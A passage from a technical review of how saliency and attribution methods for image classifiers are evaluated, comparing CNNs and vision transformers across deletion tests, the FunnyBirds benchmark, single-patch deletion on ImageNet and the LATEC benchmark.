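Deleting pixels creates strange images, which raise some methods' scores more than others. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that deleting pixels often failed to separate real maps from random ones on three CNNs and on ViT-B/16. On the CNNs, the usual tests ranked SmoothGrad first. Cohen and colleagues instead used an image generator to repaint the top-scored patches, prompted it with the network's second choice of class, and checked whether the prediction moved to that class. Grad-CAM or FullGrad did best on this test. They suspect that SmoothGrad benefits from its scattered maps, which fits the random squares that fooled ResNet-50 above. Their test depends on what the generator can paint, so it doesn't settle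 which method is better.

### Four ways to hide a patch in a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied the same problem on a transformer for breast MRI. Their network passes each slice of a scan through a ViT, combines the slices with a second transformer, and chooses between no lesion, benign and malignant. They held out 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the network classified 57% of those correctly.

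They compared seven methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-CAM and four related methods that combine gradients with attention or activations in other ways. They removed patches in one of four ways. Three replaced the patch's pixels with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked all attention to the patch, which has much the same effect as dropping its token. The deletion scores below are for four of the methods, and lower is better.

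| Map | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, the best method beats a random map by only 0.009, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps for that network beat random by 0.095 to 0.176. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, well outside the range of the test scans, so this is a harsh case, but it does show that a ViT's tolerance for removed regions has limits.

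Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on how one removes the patches, but their results support a weaker claim. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two in all four columns. Their order varies, but the margins between them are well inside the error bars. The removal method does greatly affect whether the test can separate the explanation methods at all.

Poolpol and colleagues describe another pitfall: deletion tracks one class, which favours methods that explain a specific class. Attention rollout and last-layer attention ignore the class. To correct for this, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, gradient attention rollout went from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with plain rollout at 0.413, and Grad-CAM fell back to 0.475. Some of Grad-CAM's original lead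 must have come from class information, though averaging absolute values may also have spoiled the map. They don't claim that their procedure is the best.

They recommend using attention masking for ViTs and ranking class-specific and class-agnostic methods separately. They also warn that a map can cover the lesion without being faithful. They tested only one moderately accurate network and no CNN, so their results give little guidance on which method to use in general, but their advice about testing is sound.

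### Which comparisons between a CNN and a ViT hold up

Differences in how networks respond to removal distort raw deletion and insertion scores most. A network that stops predicting the class as soon as masked squares appear will get low deletion scores, which look good, and low insertion scores, which look bad, whatever the explanation method. Chen and colleagues' results show this pattern for KernelSHAP, RISE and LIMA, with both scores lower on ResNet-101 than on ViT-L or Swin-L.

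Subtracting the score of a random map helps, but it doesn't put two networks on a common scale. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM's lead over random grew from 0.008 to 0.176 even though neither the network nor the maps changed. Token dropping doesn't solve this either, although it gives a plain ViT a cleaner test. CNNs have only approximations of it, such as layer masking, and a hierarchical transformer like Swin needs its full grid to merge neighbouring tokens. A comparison can use the same black squares on both networks, though these affect each network differently, or the best removal method for each, though the two tests then differ.

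A difference in method ranking between a CNN and a ViT is weak evidence if it comes from a single fill value, particularly when a method with scattered maps swaps rank with one whose maps highlight contiguous regions. The CNN's output may be changing just because the removed areas are scattered.

Comparing methods within one network is safer, provided that they clearly beat a random map and keep the same order under several fill values. If that order holds on both a CNN and a ViT, I'd take it as reasonable evidence that the ranking transfers, since an artefact of the masks would have to favour the same method on both. It wouldn't show that the size of the advantage transfers.

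Tests of localisation, sparseness, Max-Sensitivity and running time do not delete regions, so they add no missingness bias of their own. But LIME, RISE and the other black-box methods build their maps from masked images, so the bias can already be in the maps. If LIME localises objects better on a ViT than on a ResNet, its ViT maps may really be better, but a different fill value or training procedure might close much of the gap.

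## FunnyBirds and single-patch deletion

A network trained on images with missing pieces is less likely to react strangely when a test removes one, as Jain and colleagues found when they retrained ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images. One research group has built two attribution tests on this idea, the first with synthetic birds (2023) and the second with ImageNet photographs (2024). Both predate most of the evidence on newer transformers, and ViT-B/16 is the only transformer in either.

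### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 species of cartoon bird for *FunnyBirds*. Every bird has the same neutral body and five parts, which come in 4 beak, 6 wing, 4 foot, 3 eye and 9 tail designs. Each species is one of the 2,592 possible combinations, drawn at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Because the images come from 3D models, the researchers can remove a bird's beak and render the scene again, which leaves a plain head where a masking test would leave a black square.

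A bird without a beak would still differ from the training images if a network were trained only on complete birds, so the researchers removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of those images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. The three standard networks, VGG16 (an older CNN), ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, all reached at least 98% accuracy on complete birds.

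To score a map, Hesse and colleagues add up its values inside each part's outline, which reduces the map to five numbers. They then compute three scores from 0 to 1:

- Completeness checks which parts the map picks out, meaning those with more than a set share of its total. Half of the score depends on whether these parts are enough to identify the species, whether the prediction survives when only they remain, and whether it changes when they disappear. The other half penalises a map for picking out parts or background objects that hardly affect the output.
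- Correctness compares the five numbers with the drop in the class score when each part is removed.
- Contrastivity checks whether the map depends on the class. It uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should highlight that species' two parts more than the other map does.

With $\rho_n$ for the rank correlation between the five numbers and the five drops on image *n*,

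$$\mathrm{Correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n.$$

A map that orders the parts at random scores about 0.5 on both correctness and contrastivity. A correctness of 0.75 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.5.

The table gives completeness / correctness / contrastivity, with their average in brackets.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.92 (0.85) | 0.86 / 0.59 / 0.98 (0.81) | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.91 (0.82) |
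| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.97 / 0.69 / 0.84 (0.83) | 0.87 / 0.53 / 0.86 (0.75) | 0.92 / 0.63 / 0.74 (0.76) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.93 (0.86) | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.78 (0.69) | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.48 (0.66) |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.83 (0.78) | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.61 (0.62) | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.75 (0.77) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.69 (0.69) | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.80 (0.64) | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.67 (0.57) |
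| LIME | 0.91 / – / – | 0.86 / – / – | 0.90 / – / – |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.81 / 0.76 / – |
| Chefer's LRP method | – | – | 0.90 / 0.74 / 0.95 (0.86) |

Where a dash follows a first score, Hesse and colleagues entered a zero. LIME received zeros because they treated its map as a binary mask, which has no magnitudes to rank, and rollout received them because it produces the same map for every class. The zeros lower the published averages to about 0.30 for LIME and 0.52 for rollout, so those averages are best ignored.

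### Which methods changed places

Integrated Gradients is the most consistent method, with averages between 0.81 and 0.85. Grad-CAM ranks first on VGG16, third of the five fully scored general methods on ResNet-50, and fourth on the ViT. RISE scores higher than Input×Gradient on VGG16 and the ViT but slightly lower on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues give this as an example of the ranking changing with the backbone.

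The ranking changes between models, but the changes don't follow the division between CNNs and transformers. RISE has almost the same average on VGG16 and the ViT, and a lower one on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM drops by 0.17 from VGG16 to ResNet-50 and by only another 0.03 from ResNet-50 to the ViT. If the study had included only ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, as many comparisons do, RISE would have seemed to suit transformers better than CNNs.

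Hesse and colleagues also write that Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM "seem to work better" on CNNs. This is fair for Input×Gradient, whose average falls from 0.69 and 0.64 on the CNNs to 0.57 on the ViT. Its correctness on the ViT is 0.51, which means that its ranking of the parts has almost nothing to do with their effects. But the difference isn't overwhelming, since retraining the ViT with another random seed moved this average by 0.039, and Input×Gradient's correctness was hardly better on the CNNs.

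Grad-CAM scores higher on the ViT than on ResNet-50 for completeness and correctness, but its contrastivity of 0.48 on the ViT is no better than chance. Its maps highlighted the parts that mattered to the prediction but didn't distinguish which parts belonged to which species. The paper cites Chefer and colleagues for this version of Grad-CAM, which suggests that it combines the heads of the last attention layer. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per layer, so the maps for two species would be two mixtures of the same 12 attention maps, which may be why they differ so little. The version that uses patch tokens could behave differently.

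Of the two transformer-only methods, Chefer's LRP method has the better average on the ViT, level with Grad-CAM on VGG16, because of its completeness and contrastivity scores. RISE (0.79) and plain attention rollout (0.76) score slightly higher on correctness. Rollout's result is a little surprising because it does not use the class scores. But each picture contains a single bird, so a map of where the network attends is probably close to a map of the evidence for the predicted species. Images containing more than one class, such as a dog beside a cat, would be a harder test.

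A later result suggests that Input×Gradient fails on the ViT because of how gradients pass through it. *OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) repairs Input×Gradient's backward pass much as LibraGrad does, and adds the contribution of the bias terms. On the FunnyBirds ViT it narrowly beat Chefer's method, and its advantage over other methods was larger than on VGG-16. It also drops negative scores, removes outliers and smooths the map, so the repaired gradient may not explain all of the improvement.

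### Networks built to be explainable

FunnyBirds also covers four networks designed to supply their own explanations. BagNet classifies 33×33-pixel squares separately and combines the results, so its map shows what each square contributed. For any one picture, the layers of a B-cos network reduce to a single linear transformation of the input. 𝒳-DNN is a ReLU network without bias terms, and ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with stored patches from training images.

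BagNet had the highest average of all 24 combinations, 0.90. The B-cos network (0.82) and 𝒳-DNN (0.79) were about level with Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.81), so designing a model to be explainable did not guarantee a much higher score. ProtoPNet averaged only 0.48. Its correctness score of 0.24 is equivalent to a rank correlation of about −0.5, which means its maps tended to rank the parts in reverse order.

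ProtoPNet's original scores were wrong because of an error in the published code. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, report that fixing it raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56, which brings the average to about 0.69. They also object that the original test turned ProtoPNet's explanations into filled boxes, which often covered most of the bird. When they used the network's own similarity maps instead, correctness rose further to 0.83 and contrastivity to 0.64. The error affected only ProtoPNet, whose row in the 2023 table should no longer be quoted.

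Later papers have used FunnyBirds mainly to test new explainable networks, such as the one built on B-cos layers in *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025). *Tell me why* (2025) reports an average score of 0.92 for a network built on a large pre-trained vision model, higher than any of the 24 original combinations.

Scores from different papers need to be compared carefully. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) call their post-hoc method state of the art on FunnyBirds, with 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity on the published ResNet-50. Their comparison leaves out Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.86, 0.59 and 0.98 on the same measures in 2023. They also report a contrastivity of 0.68 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.78 in the original study, so implementation details can change a score by as much as the gap between two methods.

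Attention mixes information between patches, so an explainable transformer's score for "the beak" may include evidence from the tail. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five part-based classifiers by passing each explained region through the ViT without the other tokens. On real bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, because the classifiers had been relying on evidence from outside the explained regions. Tomczyk and colleagues then built a ViT that encodes each part only from its own patches. The rank correlation between its part scores and the effect of removing each part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing networks.

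FunnyBirds is limited by its cartoon images. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and say that these barely affected the results because the networks learned to ignore them. This is somewhat reassuring about backgrounds, but it also shows how easy the task is. They recommend using the dataset alongside a benchmark of natural images.

### One missing patch on ImageNet

Nobody can take the beak off a photographed bird and render the scene again. For natural images, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, cut each picture into 16 patches, delete one at a time and record how far the class score falls. They call the result the in-domain single-deletion score:

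$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle a_m(x_n)\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16},\; \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{-m})\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16}\Big).$$

Here $a_m(x_n)$ is the total attribution in patch *m* of picture $x_n$, $x_n^{-m}$ is the picture without that patch, *f* is the labelled class's score before the softmax, and *r* is the rank correlation. A map that ranks all 16 patches correctly scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

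Before the test, Hesse and colleagues train each network for another 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one random patch set to zero in half of the pictures. This matches the proportions in the test, where each picture needs 16 comparisons between the full picture and a masked one. Full pictures therefore make up half the test inputs, and each of the 16 masks has an equal share of the other half.

Training on masked pictures can create a new problem if the mask itself gives away the class. ROAR, an earlier test, deletes the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest and retrains the network on the result. The hole may then have the shape of the object. It also needs separate networks for each attribution method. Random patches avoid both problems, and the proof takes one line. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *H* the entropy, or uncertainty. The information that the mask carries about the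 class is

$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C) = H(M) - H(M) = 0,$$

because the choice of patch does not depend on the picture or its label, so knowing the class leaves the uncertainty about the mask unchanged. The same argument would fail for superpixels, whose outlines follow the picture's contents.

Accuracy on full pictures rose slightly after the extra training, from 76.1% to 76.9% for ResNet-50, from 71.6% to 72.1% for VGG-16 and from 81.4% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16. Accuracy after deleting the patch whose removal did the most damage rose more, from 41.9% to 54.0% for ResNet-50 and from 57.9% to 64.6% for the ViT. The ViT's smaller gain fits the earlier evidence that ViTs already handle missing patches better without this training.

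The test still evaluates maps of the retrained network rather than the original. Hesse and colleagues checked how much the two differ. Retraining changed the probability assigned to the correct class by 0.049 on average for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, while the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed from each other by 0.133. Grad-CAM maps also changed little. These checks are convincing for the two CNNs, but they don't include the ViT.

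When each fill has a matching network, the choice of fill hardly affects the ranking of methods. The ranking for zeros had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the rankings for random pixels and blur, respectively. In ordinary deletion, by contrast, Picard and colleagues could change the ranking by changing the fill.

### Why deletion curves don't compare across networks

Familiar masks remove one obstacle to comparing a CNN with a ViT. The other obstacle is calibration, which is how closely a network's probabilities match how often it is right. Two networks can use the same evidence in the same way and differ only in confidence.

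Suppose the zebra network chooses between "zebra" and one other class, so that its 0.9 and 0.1 are probabilities. Halving the raw scores before the softmax changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 but leaves the prediction the same for every mask. The best possible deletion score rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the best possible insertion score falls from 0.80 to 0.69. Both changes look like worse attribution, even though the maps of patch importance differ only by a constant factor.

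A rank correlation avoids this weakness. All 16 drops are measured from the same full-picture score, so their order depends only on the order of the 16 masked scores. Halving every score, or rescaling them in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the correlation unchanged. Hesse and colleagues therefore use the single-deletion score to compare networks and reject deletion curves for that purpose.

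However, the rank correlation can still depend on how a network combines its evidence. Deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, as occlusion does on the zebra picture. A real network with such redundancy would produce small, unequal drops, and a sensible map could score badly for getting their order wrong. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations of patches, and argue that any explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out.

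As with single-pixel infidelity, occlusion produces the best possible map on this test. It would score 1 if it used the same 16 patches and the same fill. A high score therefore means only that a map agrees with single-patch occlusion. Occlusion isn't among the methods tested.

### How the 23 methods did

The study covers 23 methods: 19 on ResNet-50, two that need a transformer, and the built-in maps of two explainable networks. The table shows twelve results for ResNet-50, next to results from two older tests on the network without extra training. The first test deletes single patches, and the second deletes patches cumulatively. Higher is better in every column.

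| Method on ResNet-50 | In-domain single deletion | Single deletion, no extra training | Cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random fill image | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero fill image | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
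| Integrated Gradients, random fill image, absolute | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero fill image, absolute | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 |
| Input×Gradient, absolute | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.242 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.188 |

Even the best of these maps has a rank correlation of only about 0.25 with the effects of deleting a patch. Grad-CAM leads clearly on both older tests, but Integrated Gradients with a random fill image scores slightly higher after the network gets extra training on images with missing patches. The methods still rank in mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the first two columns.

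SmoothGrad lowers the in-domain test score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with, but it improves the scores of both signed gradient methods under cumulative deletion. Cohen and colleagues suspected that ordinary deletion gives SmoothGrad's scattered maps undeservedly good scores, and this result suggests the same.

The scores describe only whole patches, so a map could mark the wrong pixels inside the right patch without scoring lower. Cutting the picture into 64 patches gives a similar ranking (rank correlation 0.90), but most methods then score between 0 and 0.06, so the test barely separates them.

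### Keeping the sign

Taking absolute values roughly halves the score of Integrated Gradients, from 0.255 to 0.125 with the random fill image and from 0.196 to 0.111 with zeros. One likely reason is that pixel values are summed over each patch. If some pixels in a patch add 5 to the class score and others subtract 4, the patch's net contribution is 1, but the absolute map gives it a value of 9. Patches whose pixels largely cancel out then rank above patches that matter more to the class score. Input×Gradient shows the opposite effect, scoring 0.070 with signs and 0.103 without, so signs help only if they are accurate enough.

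Earlier studies had found that absolute values work better, and they also do better in every pair on the cumulative test. Hesse and colleagues traced the disagreement to the fact that this test computes the map once, on the full picture, and keeps using it when most of the picture has gone. When they recomputed the map after every deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and both kinds of Integrated Gradients became the best methods. They hypothesize that signs are informative about small changes to a picture and sizes about large ones, which fits the data.

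FunnyBirds gives a second reason to keep the sign of attributions. On all three backbones, taking absolute values slightly raised the completeness of Integrated Gradients but lowered its contrastivity, most on the ViT (from 0.91 to 0.74). Without the sign, a part that counts against a species looks like evidence for it. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values, which puts Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage on any question about classes.

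### Architecture, size and accuracy

Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16. The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across backbones. On the ViT, Chefer's LRP method tied for first with Integrated Gradients from a random fill image, and attention rollout ranked in the middle. Hesse and colleagues plot these results but do not give the numbers.

The low scores on the ViT are not necessarily due to attention, because changes within the ResNet family had similar effects:

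- Scores fell steadily with depth, from ResNet-18 through ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to ResNet-152.
- Almost every method scored lower on a wider ResNet-50.
- Removing batch normalisation improved every method tested, and removing the bias terms as well improved almost all of them further.
- Explaining the probability after the softmax gave worse maps than explaining the raw class score.

Repeating the experiments on VGG networks gave the same pattern for depth, normalisation, biases and softmax. It makes sense that removing biases helps Input×Gradient, which leaves them out of its maps.

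The two explainable networks, B-cos (0.314) and BagNet (0.797), scored well above ResNet-50's best post-hoc map. BagNet's lead is real, but it is partly due to the design of the test. BagNet adds up evidence from small squares of the image, so deleting a patch removes roughly that patch's share of the total and little else. Single-patch deletion therefore suits BagNet much better than it suits a network that combines distant patches, regardless of the explanation method.

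Hesse and colleagues plot each network's best attribution score against its accuracy and find a trade-off between the two. BagNet has 68.4% accuracy after the extra training, B-cos 75.8% and ResNet-50 76.9%, while the ViT has the highest accuracy at 82.7%. Making a ResNet deeper lowers attribution quality more, for the same gain in accuracy, than making it wider. Grad-CAM and a close variant score best on the networks that are easier to explain, and Integrated Gradients scores best on the harder ones. Most of the networks are variants of ResNet, so the results are better evidence of a trade-off within that family than of a general one.

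The group's two tests also give different results for ResNet-50 and the ViT. On ImageNet, methods generally did worse on the ViT. On the birds, correctness was higher on the ViT than on ResNet-50 for Integrated Gradients (0.65 against 0.59), Grad-CAM (0.70 against 0.55) and RISE (0.79 against 0.56), and lower only for Input×Gradient. Both tests rank the effects of single deletions on networks that saw deletions in training, so neither masking artefacts nor calibration is an obvious explanation. But the tasks differ, since the bird test uses five distinct parts of a cartoon and the ImageNet test uses 16 arbitrary squares of a photograph. Whether a ViT is harder to explain than a ResNet seems to depend on what it has learned to recognise.

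## LATEC: seventeen methods under twenty metrics

Hesse and colleagues judged attribution maps with a few scores of their own design. LATEC, the 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, instead evaluates 17 existing methods with 20 existing metrics and combines the results so that no single metric decides the outcome. It is also the main source for the claim that method rankings carry over from CNNs to transformers.

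### The design

Fourteen of the methods run on both kinds of network: occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, LRP, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. DeepLIFT SHAP averages the result over several reference images. The other three need a transformer: the raw attention weights of the last layer, attention rollout, and Chefer's LRP method.

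LATEC covers 2D images, 3D medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each. The image networks are ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 (a smaller CNN) and DeiT-S. The image datasets are ImageNet, retina scans in 4 classes and satellite pictures in 45 classes. LATEC tests 14 methods on each CNN and 17 on DeiT-S, which gives 2,700 combinations for images across the three datasets and 20 metrics. The 3D scans add another 2,700, and the point clouds, where LATEC uses no CAM methods, add 2,160, bringing the total to 7,560.

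Klein and colleagues trained their own networks for the retina and satellite pictures, and the three were almost equally accurate (at least 99.7% on retina scans and 95.4 to 95.7% on satellite pictures). Differences in accuracy therefore can't explain much on those two datasets.

### From scores to ranks

Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. Their raw scores can't simply be averaged, since a correlation lies between −1 and 1 while infidelity has no upper limit. LATEC therefore turns them into ranks:

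1. Rescale the scores and take the median over 50 pictures for each combination of method, metric, network and dataset.
2. Average these medians over the nine pairs of image network and dataset.
3. Rank the 17 methods on each metric.
4. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks over all the metrics for one criterion.

The standard deviation shows how much a method's rank varies across metrics. A method with a mean rank of 8 could rank near the middle on every metric, or first on half of them and fifteenth on the other half.

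Ranks show only which method did better, and LATEC includes no random map for comparison, so a method could come first without being good. The 50 pictures are also a fairly small sample. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) ranked methods on ResNet-50 separately for each picture and found that the order often changed. They measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On photographs of cars, alpha ranged from 0.07 to 0.61 depending on the metric.

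They also estimated that a benchmark needs between 26% and 81% of their 100 to 200 pictures to keep the same winner with 95% probability, depending on which methods are compared, so 50 pictures would sometimes be too few. LATEC pools nine pairs of network and dataset, which helps with this problem. Gomez and Mouchère raised the average agreement by 0.06 by adding masked pictures to the training, much as Hesse and colleagues did, but LATEC uses networks trained in the usual way.

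### The results on images

The table gives each method's mean rank out of 17, with the spread in brackets. Lower ranks are better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.0) | 7.0 (0.8) |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 (3.4) | 4.2 (3.3) | 17.0 (0.0) |
| Input×Gradient | 7.1 (3.9) | 9.8 (4.3) | 4.3 (0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 (3.8) | 8.3 (5.2) | 3.0 (0.0) |
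| DeepLIFT | 7.5 (3.4) | 9.3 (4.9) | 2.0 (0.0) |
| Chefer's LRP method | 7.5 (6.0) | 8.2 (4.4) | 12.3 (1.2) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7.6 (5.3) | 8.0 (3.7) | 4.7 (0.5) |
| Score-CAM | 7.9 (4.9) | 10.5 (3.6) | 8.0 (0.8) |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 (3.3) | 6.5 (3.3) | 12.0 (0.8) |
| Attention rollout | 8.8 (5.2) | 7.0 (3.7) | 15.7 (0.5) |
| Occlusion | 9.3 (5.1) | 9.0 (4.4) | 10.0 (0.8) |
| Raw attention | 9.4 (4.7) | 6.5 (4.8) | 8.7 (1.2) |
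| Grad-CAM++ | 9.5 (3.7) | 12.3 (2.7) | 14.0 (0.8) |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 (3.0) | 5.5 (2.6) | 12.3 (1.7) |
| LRP | 12.5 (4.0) | 11.2 (4.5) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 (2.7) | 14.5 (4.3) | 14.3 (1.7) |
| LIME | 14.7 (2.9) | 14.5 (4.7) | 6.7 (0.9) |

Most differences in faithfulness are small. If eleven independent metrics ranked a method at random, its mean rank would usually fall between 6 and 12. Twelve of the 17 methods, including Grad-CAM, fall in that range. Only DeepLIFT SHAP and, narrowly, Expected Gradients do better, while LRP, KernelSHAP and LIME do worse. Some of the metrics resemble each other, so the true range for chance is wider.

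Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice and note that none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it. DeepLIFT SHAP is slightly ahead of it on faithfulness for images. Both methods average over many reference images, and both rank above their single-reference versions, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (7.5 each). This agrees with the single-patch test of Hesse and colleagues, where Integrated Gradients did better with a random fill image than with zeros.

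The recommendation is weaker outside images. On point clouds, Expected Gradients has a mean faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, behind seven other methods.

Expected Gradients' lead in robustness also depends on how one counts the metrics. It comes first on three closely related metrics, which divide the change in the map by the change in the input, the output or the hidden features. On the other three it comes sixth, seventh and ninth. Integrated Gradients comes first on Max-Sensitivity and on a similar metric, the local Lipschitz estimate, but between 11th and 13th on the rest. A user who cares about the largest change in a map would therefore choose Integrated Gradients, even though Expected Gradients does better on average.

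LIME and KernelSHAP rank near the bottom on both faithfulness and robustness, and Klein and colleagues advise against them for high-dimensional inputs. But they gave each method only ten masked copies of a picture to estimate the importance of 196 patches, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 for LIME. Such a small sample would make any map noisy and unstable, so the low ranks are weak evidence against the methods. The sample size may not fully explain the low ranks, though, because LIME had the best faithfulness rank on point clouds with the same ten samples.

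### How much the metrics disagree

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues had already found before LATEC that popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly with one another, and that the method ranked best by one metric is often ranked worst by another.

Klein and colleagues test whether the metrics for a criterion agree more than they would by chance. For each method, network and dataset, they use a one-sided Levene's test at a 10% significance level to check whether the ranks vary less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks vary significantly less in 44% of cases for faithfulness, 40% for robustness and 100% for complexity. Each test has only eleven ranks for faithfulness and six for robustness, so it could easily miss real agreement.

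Agreement between metrics varies greatly by explanation method. The faithfulness ranks pass in every case for Expected Gradients and never for occlusion. For KernelSHAP they pass in 78% of cases, because the metrics agree in ranking it low. The average spread in faithfulness ranks is similar across networks, at 3.35 on ResNet-50, 3.31 on EfficientNet-b0 and 3.45 on DeiT.

Klein and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to some metrics resembling the methods they evaluate. Occlusion, which blanks out squares, ranks third on region perturbation, a metric that also removes whole squares. It ranks 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which remove much smaller pieces. This bias would be expected from Yeh and colleagues' proof about infidelity.

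Metrics that work alike, such as deletion and pixel flipping, tend to produce similar rankings. The ROAD metric, which fills removed pixels with noisy interpolations to keep the picture realistic, correlates negatively with them. Among the other metrics, pixel flipping fills with black, region perturbation with random values and IROF with the average colour. Some of the apparent disagreement between metrics could therefore come from the fill effect that Picard and colleagues found.

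Averaging reduces the influence of any one metric but gives more weight to ideas that researchers have turned into several metrics. Averaging eleven faithfulness criteria is therefore not a neutral measurement decision, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that choosing a single criterion isn't either.

### Why attention methods have the widest spread

Across the faithfulness metrics, the ranks of the three attention methods have an average spread of 5.3, compared with 3.8 for the other 14 methods and about 4.9 for random ranks. Chefer's method comes first on region perturbation, pixel flipping and ROAD, but 16th on faithfulness correlation and IROF and last on sufficiency, which checks whether pictures with similar maps get the same prediction.

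Klein and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and they call for more research into how these metrics interact with attention and transformers. The metrics' settings explain some of it. Faithfulness correlation hides 224 pixels at a time, and at that setting it couldn't separate the methods in the 2026 benchmark. Sufficiency needs several images with the same label, and Klein and colleagues admit that a sample of 50 from ImageNet almost never contains them. Without these two metrics, the mean rank of Chefer's method improves from 7.5 to 5.6, close to the 5.3 of Expected Gradients. Dropping a different pair of metrics could make its rank worse.

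The pooled table also compares the attention methods' scores on DeiT alone with every other method's average over DeiT and two CNNs. If a metric's scores are lower on DeiT whatever the method, the attention methods look worse than they are. On DeiT alone, Chefer's method ranks second of 17 for faithfulness and rollout ranks fourth. But pooling can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Levene tests use separate rankings for each network, and the attention methods' faithfulness ranks still pass in only 17% of cases.

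### Do the rankings carry over to DeiT?

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings "typically generalize well" across datasets and networks, except for CAM methods and LRP. Their appendix gives one ranking for the two CNNs combined and another for DeiT. The table below leaves out the three attention methods and renumbers the rest from 1 to 14 to make the two lists comparable. Half ranks are ties.

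| Method | Faithfulness: CNNs | Faithfulness: DeiT | Robustness: CNNs | Robustness: DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 11 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Score-CAM | 5 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion | 8.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
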